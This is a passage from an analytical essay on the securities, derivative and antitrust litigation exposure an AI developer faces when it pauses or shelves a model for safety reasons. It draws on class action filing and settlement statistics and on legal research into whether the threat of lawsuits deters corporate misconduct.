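When OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online asked whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra was false, and the specific test failures reported in the press support it. But the suspicion makes a good third version, in which a company cites safety to excuse a failed run.

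Here the model has only minor safety faults, and the company shelves it because it is barely better than the old one. On September 28 the company blames safety. This excuse makes the company look better, since investors may conclude that the model is too powerful to sell. The shares fall from $125 to $115. On October 19 a newspaper publishes the model's real results, and the shares fall to $100.

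Anyone who bought at $115 during those three weeks has a strong claim. The company's reason for its own decision is a present fact, so the forecast protection does not apply, and the executives who made the decision must have known the true reason. If an honest announcement would have dropped the price straight to $100, these buyers overpaid by $15 a share, or $1.5 billion on 100 million shares. Someone who bought in August and held lost $25 a share but has no claim over the false reason, because it did not affect the price they paid.

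The case would be harder to decide if both reasons were true. A company that shelves a model because it is both unsafe and disappointing may mislead investors if it mentions only the safety problem.

The derivative suit would probably still fail. Directors may decline to sell a weak product, and the false explanation does not make that decision disloyal. The explanation could matter if the directors had joined in the lie or stood to gain from it, for example if one of them was selling shares in early October.

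The charter clause would not protect the board in this version, because directors cannot turn a commercial decision into a safety decision by calling it one. The ordinary balancing duty would apply, but a shareholder would still struggle to win, since keeping a disappointing model off the market mostly serves shareholders' interests.

| What investors heard | Securities claim | Derivative claim | PBC claim |
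|---|---|---|---|
| No launch date, and the true reason | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| October, from an executive who knew about the failed tests | Probably survives if he also knew the date was unrealistic | Fails over the shelving; probably fails over the promise | Fails |
| A false safety reason | Probably survives for people who bought before the truth came out | Probably fails unless directors took part in the lie | Probably fails, but without help from the charter clause |

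### OpenAI's current investors and listed partners

Rule 10b-5, the securities fraud rule, also covers shares in private companies like OpenAI, so an investor who joined a funding round because of a false statement about a model could sue. But private shares have no efficient market price, so each investor would have to prove that they personally relied on the statement. Large investors can usually do that, since they receive documents and ask questions before they buy. A dispute is therefore more likely to involve one large investor than a class of thousands.

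OpenAI's outside investors include Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Both are listed, as are suppliers such as Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia, so a pause at OpenAI could affect people who own shares in those companies but not in OpenAI.

People who bought Microsoft shares would have trouble suing OpenAI for misdescribing its own model. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re CCIV / Lucid Motors* (2024) that investors who had bought shares in a company planning to merge with the carmaker Lucid could not sue over what Lucid had said about itself. The same reasoning would bar Microsoft shareholders' claims against OpenAI. GM's investors were able to sue Cruise, but Cruise was GM's subsidiary, and its business was part of what they had bought.

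A Microsoft shareholder would have to sue Microsoft over its own statements. The shareholder could have a claim if Microsoft's finance chief forecast higher sales from a new OpenAI model after OpenAI had privately warned her that the model was failing its tests, and if the shareholder found evidence of that warning. If OpenAI had told her nothing, she would have no guilty knowledge. A data center company would run a similar risk if it told investors that its customers were expanding without interruption when its largest customer had just stopped training.

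Loss causation would also be harder to prove against a partner such as Microsoft or Nvidia, because one OpenAI model is a small part of its business. OpenAI announced the shelving on the eve of a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump, so economists would have to separate the effects of the two events on the partner's share price.

### Why a joint pause is riskier

Chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, 2026, two days before OpenAI's second pause. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing as customers, and their claim does not depend on whether a company is listed.

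A pause that OpenAI decided on alone would not be an agreement of this kind. The subscribers must allege facts that suggest companies agreed to act together, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by several companies is not enough by itself.

The plaintiffs have some material to support their claim. A week before the suit, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival developers, though he might find it hard to get them to agree, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI has also said that it will work with other developers on safety standards and that it supports international rules on when development should slow or stop. But discussing a possible agreement is different from making one. OpenAI can also point to its own reasons for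 each decision, namely a security incident in September and a failed set of tests.

If the companies did agree to pause, safety would be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could reply that they were agreeing on test methods, which courts treat more leniently, but an agreement not to release models before a certain date looks much more like the engineers' ban. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses.

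Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt these principles. Carrying out the promise could create an additional problem for OpenAI because it could involve the kind of agreement that antitrust law restricts, and shareholders could then sue directors who had knowingly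 broken the law. Because the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the directors could probably decline to carry it out if their lawyers advised them that it was illegal.

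## How often these suits succeed and whether they change conduct

Investors file a little over 200 securities class actions a year in the United States. More than half of recent ones have ended in dismissal, and most of the others settle for a small fraction of what investors could claim. It is much less clear whether the threat of being sued changes how companies behave. Economists have studied this using changes in the law, but they have mostly measured outcomes such as patents and earnings forecasts, not decisions to hold back a dangerous product.

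### How many companies investors sue

Two consulting firms publish the main counts of securities class actions. Cornerstone Research works with Stanford Law School, and NERA keeps its own database. Both counted 207 new suits in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* and The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026). The match is a coincidence, because Cornerstone includes some state-court suits and NERA does not.

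Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) and NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) both report that filings rose in the first half of 2026. The Cornerstone settlement figures below come from two reports titled *Securities Class Action Settlements*, one covering 2025 and the other (2026) covering the first half of 2026.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
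|---|---|---|
| New suits (Cornerstone) | 207 | 121 |
| New suits (NERA) | 207 | 118 |
| AI-related suits (Cornerstone) | 16 | 15 |
| AI-related suits (NERA) | 17 | 18 |
| Median settlement (Cornerstone) | $17.3 million | $20.0 million |
| Median settlement (NERA) | $17.3 million | $18 million |
| Median settlement as a share of estimated losses (Cornerstone) | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Investors sued about 3.8% of the companies on the two main American exchanges in 2025, according to NERA. Cornerstone Research puts the figure at 10.8% for the large communications and information technology companies in the S&P 500.

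The risk is much higher after a sharp fall in the share price, but a suit is still not certain. Klausner, Curry and Hegland (2020), in *Stock Drop Lawsuits*, looked at every one-day fall of at least 10% in 2017, after subtracting the movement of the whole market, and checked which ones led to a fraud suit. For the largest quarter of listed companies, the results were:

| Fall in one day | Share that led to a suit |
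|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 13% |
| 15% to 20% | 27.7% |
| More than 20% | About 40% |

These figures probably understate the risk for a leading AI developer. Lawyers choose cases partly by how much money is at stake, and the median fall in market value that led to a suit against one of these large companies was $1.1 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's market value would be more than 100 times as large.

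Klausner and colleagues also doubted that 40% of the biggest falls reflected fraud rather than just bad news. If they are right, a developer that is completely honest about a pause may still have to defend a lawsuit.

### What counts as an AI-related suit

Cornerstone Research counts a suit as AI-related if the allegations concern AI and the company develops AI, makes products for AI infrastructure or uses AI in its business. A dispute over a data center's electricity supply can therefore qualify. Of the 15 suits it counted in the first half of 2026, seven concerned the development of AI and five concerned data centers.

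Cornerstone has no safety category for AI-related suits. The closest category, self-driving vehicles, accounts for only 4 of the 72 suits from 2020 to June 2026. Some of the other 68 may also involve safety, but the published categories do not show how many.

*Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (Flores, Starykh and Velikova) reports that 43% of securities class actions filed in 2025 involved missed earnings guidance, while 13% involved regulatory problems. If a safety delay made an AI developer miss its revenue forecast, a resulting suit might be counted in these statistics as an ordinary earnings case.

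AI-related suits are few, but they involve very large companies. In the first half of 2026 they made up 13% of Cornerstone's main count and 73% of the total fall in market value at the end of the periods covered by the suits, or $385 billion out of $529 billion. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor who oversees the university's database of these suits, said this showed the influence of "a small number of high-impact matters", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026). The dollar figures include falls unrelated to the alleged fraud, so they are not estimates of damages.

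It is too early to say whether AI-related suits succeed more often than others. Cornerstone Research's percentages imply that 14 of the 36 AI-related suits filed from 2021 to 2024 had ended in dismissal by the end of 2025, 8 had settled and 14 were continuing. Investors did relatively well in the suits filed in 2021 and 2022, but there were only 14 of those.

### How the suits end

Excluding merger disputes, 46% of the federal suits filed from 1997 to 2025 settled and 45% were dismissed. Most of the rest are still pending. Investors have done worse in more recent suits. Of those filed from 2015 to 2022, 39% settled and 54% were dismissed.

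Most cases turn on the motion to dismiss, in which the company argues that the complaint is too weak to go forward. Companies filed one in 96% of the cases NERA studied from 2016 to 2025. The D&O Diary's summary of the results implies that, out of every 100 such cases:

- In 21, the investors dropped the suit before the judge ruled.
- In 45, the judge granted the motion.
- In 28, the judge let at least part of the case continue.
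- The other 6 ended in some other way before a ruling, probably often by settlement.

The 28 surviving cases pose the greater risk to a company because investors in those cases can demand its internal documents. An AI developer's test results and safety staff's messages could then become evidence.

Trials are extremely rare. Only 22 of the federal suits filed since 1997 have reached one. Juries decided three cases in the first half of 2026. Exxon won one, and the defendants in a case about the vaccine maker Vaxart won another. In the third, Elon Musk was found liable for misleading investors about the number of fake accounts on Twitter.

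Bigger cases settle for a smaller share of the damages that investors' lawyers might claim, as estimated by Cornerstone Research. In 2025 the median settlement was 33.4% of estimated damages when the estimate was under $25 million, and 3.0% when it was above $1 billion. The estimates are based on the falls in the share price on the days when the truth allegedly came out, and Cornerstone cautions that they are not investors' actual economic losses.

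Take the imaginary company that hid a danger, lost $30 billion of market value when the truth came out and owed investors $3.6 billion in damages. At the 2025 median for large cases, it would settle for:

3.0% × $3.6 billion = $108 million, or less than 0.4% of the fall in its market value

A company with very damaging documents could pay much more, as Merck did over Vioxx.

The median case that settled in 2025 had lasted 3.5 years. By then, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in dispute several times. In 61% of the Rule 10b-5 fraud cases that settled in the first half of 2026, shareholders had also filed a derivative suit.

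### Who pays

Most listed companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which usually has three parts. The first pays directors and executives directly when the company cannot, for example because it is bankrupt. The second reimburses the company for defending them. The third covers the company itself when investors sue it under securities law. The company pays anything above the policy's limit.

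Individuals very rarely pay with their own money. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors, meaning those who are not also executives, had done so. The best-known cases were at Enron and WorldCom, which both went bankrupt after huge accounting frauds.

Insurers could still give executives a reason to be careful by charging careless companies more or inspecting their safety procedures. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered.

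Some insurers now want to avoid AI claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. The exclusion is broad enough to remove coverage for claims about developing or using AI, or about a company's statements on AI. Under such a policy, an AI developer would be uninsured for almost any suit over a pause or a release.

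The existence of this wording does not show how common it is, and a large developer would probably refuse it. A developer that had to accept it would bear the whole cost of a settlement. Its directors would be personally exposed if it went bankrupt, and that risk would give them a stronger reason to make sure its safety statements were accurate.

### Suits that follow accidents

*Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (Strauss, 2022) found that judges dismissed event-driven suits less often than other securities class actions. The study counted a suit as event-driven if the alleged misconduct mainly harmed people other than shareholders, such as patients or drivers. It covered 399 class actions from 2010 to 2015, excluding merger disputes and suits against financial, services and utility companies. Critics call event-driven suits opportunistic, but if most of them were baseless, judges should dismiss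 them more often than other suits.

| | Event-driven suits | Other suits |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 66 | 333 |
| Dismissed | 36% | 55% |
| Average settlement | $24.3 million | $7.2 million |
| Cited only investigations by regulators other than the SEC | More than 70% | 4% |
| Average assets of the company | $29.6 billion | $8 billion |

The gap in dismissal rates remained at about 20 percentage points after Strauss adjusted for company size, the length of the period covered by the suit and several signs of a strong case. That gap may partly explain the gap in average settlements, because her averages appear to count dismissed suits as settlements of zero.

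*Are Event Driven Cases More Often Frivolous or Successful* (The D&O Diary, 2023) describes how investors' lawyers have used Strauss's results to argue that these suits are "frequently successful". Strauss is more cautious. A company dealing with an accident may face regulators, injured customers and shareholders at once, and may settle a weak shareholder suit to have one less problem. Government investigations also give investors facts they could not have found themselves. The study shows a correlation based on only 66 event-driven suits, and it cannot separate these explanations from the merits of the cases.

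Strauss's definition of event-driven suits affects how suits over safety pauses are classified. When a company misleads investors about a drug, she counts the suit as event-driven if the drug is already on sale and hurting people, but not if regulators refuse to approve it because of its side effects, since no patient could buy it. By the same logic, a suit over an AI model withdrawn after it had injured people would be event-driven. A suit over a model that the developer held back before release would count as an ordinary suit, and judges dismissed those more often.

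A precautionary pause would be less likely to prompt a government investigation, so investors would have less evidence, which protects honest and dishonest developers alike. Strauss cites research suggesting that the 1995 securities litigation act blocked some reasonable suits that lacked hard evidence, such as an SEC investigation. A high dismissal rate therefore does not prove that all the failed suits were baseless.

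Strauss also asked whether event-driven suits protect the public. In about a fifth of them, shareholders recovered money but neither the victims nor any regulator did, so the suits may sometimes punish misconduct that would otherwise go unpunished. But shareholders may be happy for managers to take risks with other people's safety if the company probably won't get caught. And because companies can often avoid liability by being vague or saying nothing, the suits may discourage the detailed safety disclosures that would be most useful to outsiders.

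In *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation*, Columbia law professors Merritt Fox and Joshua Mitts argue that the fall in a share price after a disaster is a poor measure of how much a misleading statement had inflated the price. In a hypothetical example, inflation accounts for only $12 of a $30 fall. Their argument is about how to calculate damages, not how often such suits succeed.

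Marc Gross, who published a rebuttal in the same journal, says courts often overlook the role of reputation when they assess how misleading statements affect share prices, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *Event-Driven Securities Litigation* (2024). His point has some force for AI developers, because investors may stop trusting a company's other test results if it hides a failed safety test, and the part of the share-price loss due to that distrust comes from the deception rather than the danger.

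A recent ruling supports the skeptics. On July 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a decision to let investors sue Boeing as a class. It held that the investors had to explain how they would calculate the inflation in Boeing's share price on any given day, and that listing possible methods was not enough. Investors suing over a hidden AI danger would face the same difficulty, because they would have to estimate what the shares would have been worth if the market had known about a risk that had not yet caused harm.

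### When states made derivative suits harder

Companies that face more lawsuits differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of the lawsuits. Economists address this problem with natural experiments, in which the law changes for only some companies.

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before filing any derivative suit, even if asking would be futile. Researchers compared companies incorporated in these states, before and after adoption, with companies incorporated elsewhere.

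Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), found that companies covered by new laws that made some shareholder lawsuits harder to bring spent more on research and produced more patents, including more exploratory ones. They concluded that the threat of lawsuits discourages managers from taking risks on new technology.

Ian Appel found in *Governance by Litigation* that the laws led companies to adopt more provisions that protect managers from shareholders, such as staggered boards. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that companies covered by the laws also published more earnings forecasts and longer discussions of their results.

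All three studies assume that the laws reduced the threat of derivative suits. Dain Donelson and three colleagues tested that assumption in 2022 and found little evidence that the laws had reduced such suits. If they are right, something else may have caused the changes in research, governance and disclosure.

The results would also be hard to apply to AI developers even if the assumption held. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, never adopted a universal demand law, so the studies do not show what would happen if it became harder to sue their directors. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, did adopt one, so SpaceX's shareholders must make a demand on the board as well as meet the company's 3% ownership threshold.

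Patent counts are also a poor measure of safety. A company that worries less about lawsuits might release risky products sooner or spend more on long-term safety research, and either could increase the number of patents.

### When the Ninth Circuit made fraud suits harder

In July 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case about the computer maker Silicon Graphics that investors had to plead facts strongly suggesting at least "deliberate recklessness". Most other federal appeals courts were less strict. The ruling applied in nine western states, including California, so researchers could compare companies there with companies elsewhere in the country.

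In *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (2018), Justin Hopkins found that misreporting in financial statements increased at companies in the Ninth Circuit, relative to companies elsewhere, after a 1999 ruling made securities fraud suits harder to bring there. This suggests that the threat of suits had deterred some companies from misreporting.

Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied how companies' earnings forecasts changed when new legal rules raised or lowered the risk of a suit. When the risk fell, companies published fewer forecasts, mainly fewer forecasts of bad news. Companies seem to announce bad news early partly to protect themselves from being sued for hiding it.

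This finding is the most relevant to a safety pause, because a pause is bad news that a company can announce or conceal. It suggests that the threat of a fraud suit would encourage a developer to disclose a pause. But it does not show that the threat would make the developer more willing to pause, and a developer could also avoid announcing bad news by releasing the model.

The timing of the ruling is the main weakness of these comparisons. Technology shares crashed in 2000, and many technology companies were in California. Researchers can adjust for a company's industry, but they cannot be sure this removes the effect of the crash. The legal standard has also changed since 1999, because the Supreme Court set a national test for pleading scienter in 2007.

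### What the studies can tell an AI developer

None of these natural experiments measures safety pauses, or even product recalls, workplace injuries or pollution. Those outcomes would be more relevant than patents, but some would be hard to interpret. For example, more recalls could mean companies were making more dangerous products, or that they were quicker to withdraw them.

A better study would measure how long companies took to act after the first serious warning. Researchers could, for example, compare the time between the first reports of a drug's side effects and its withdrawal, before and after a change in the law. This would be much harder for AI because there are only a few listed developers, and outsiders usually cannot see when a developer first learned of a danger. They may never hear about a model that a developer decided not to release.

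The litigation statistics do allow a rough comparison of costs. Suppose a developer holds back a model that it expected to earn $4 billion in its first year, or about $77 million a week. Its shares fall, and investors sue for $3.6 billion. If the suit has a 46% chance of settling, the long-run average, and would settle for 3% of the claim:

46% × 3% × $3.6 billion = about $50 million

The expected settlement is less than one week's revenue from the model. If the chance of a suit were only 13%, as it was for the smaller share-price falls in Klausner and colleagues' study, the expected cost would be about $6.5 million.

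This estimate leaves out legal fees, executives' time and the small chance of a very large settlement. It also uses averages from all kinds of cases, so it probably overstates the cost for a developer that told the truth and understates it for one that lied. But the legal costs would have to be many times higher to matter as much as a delay of several months.
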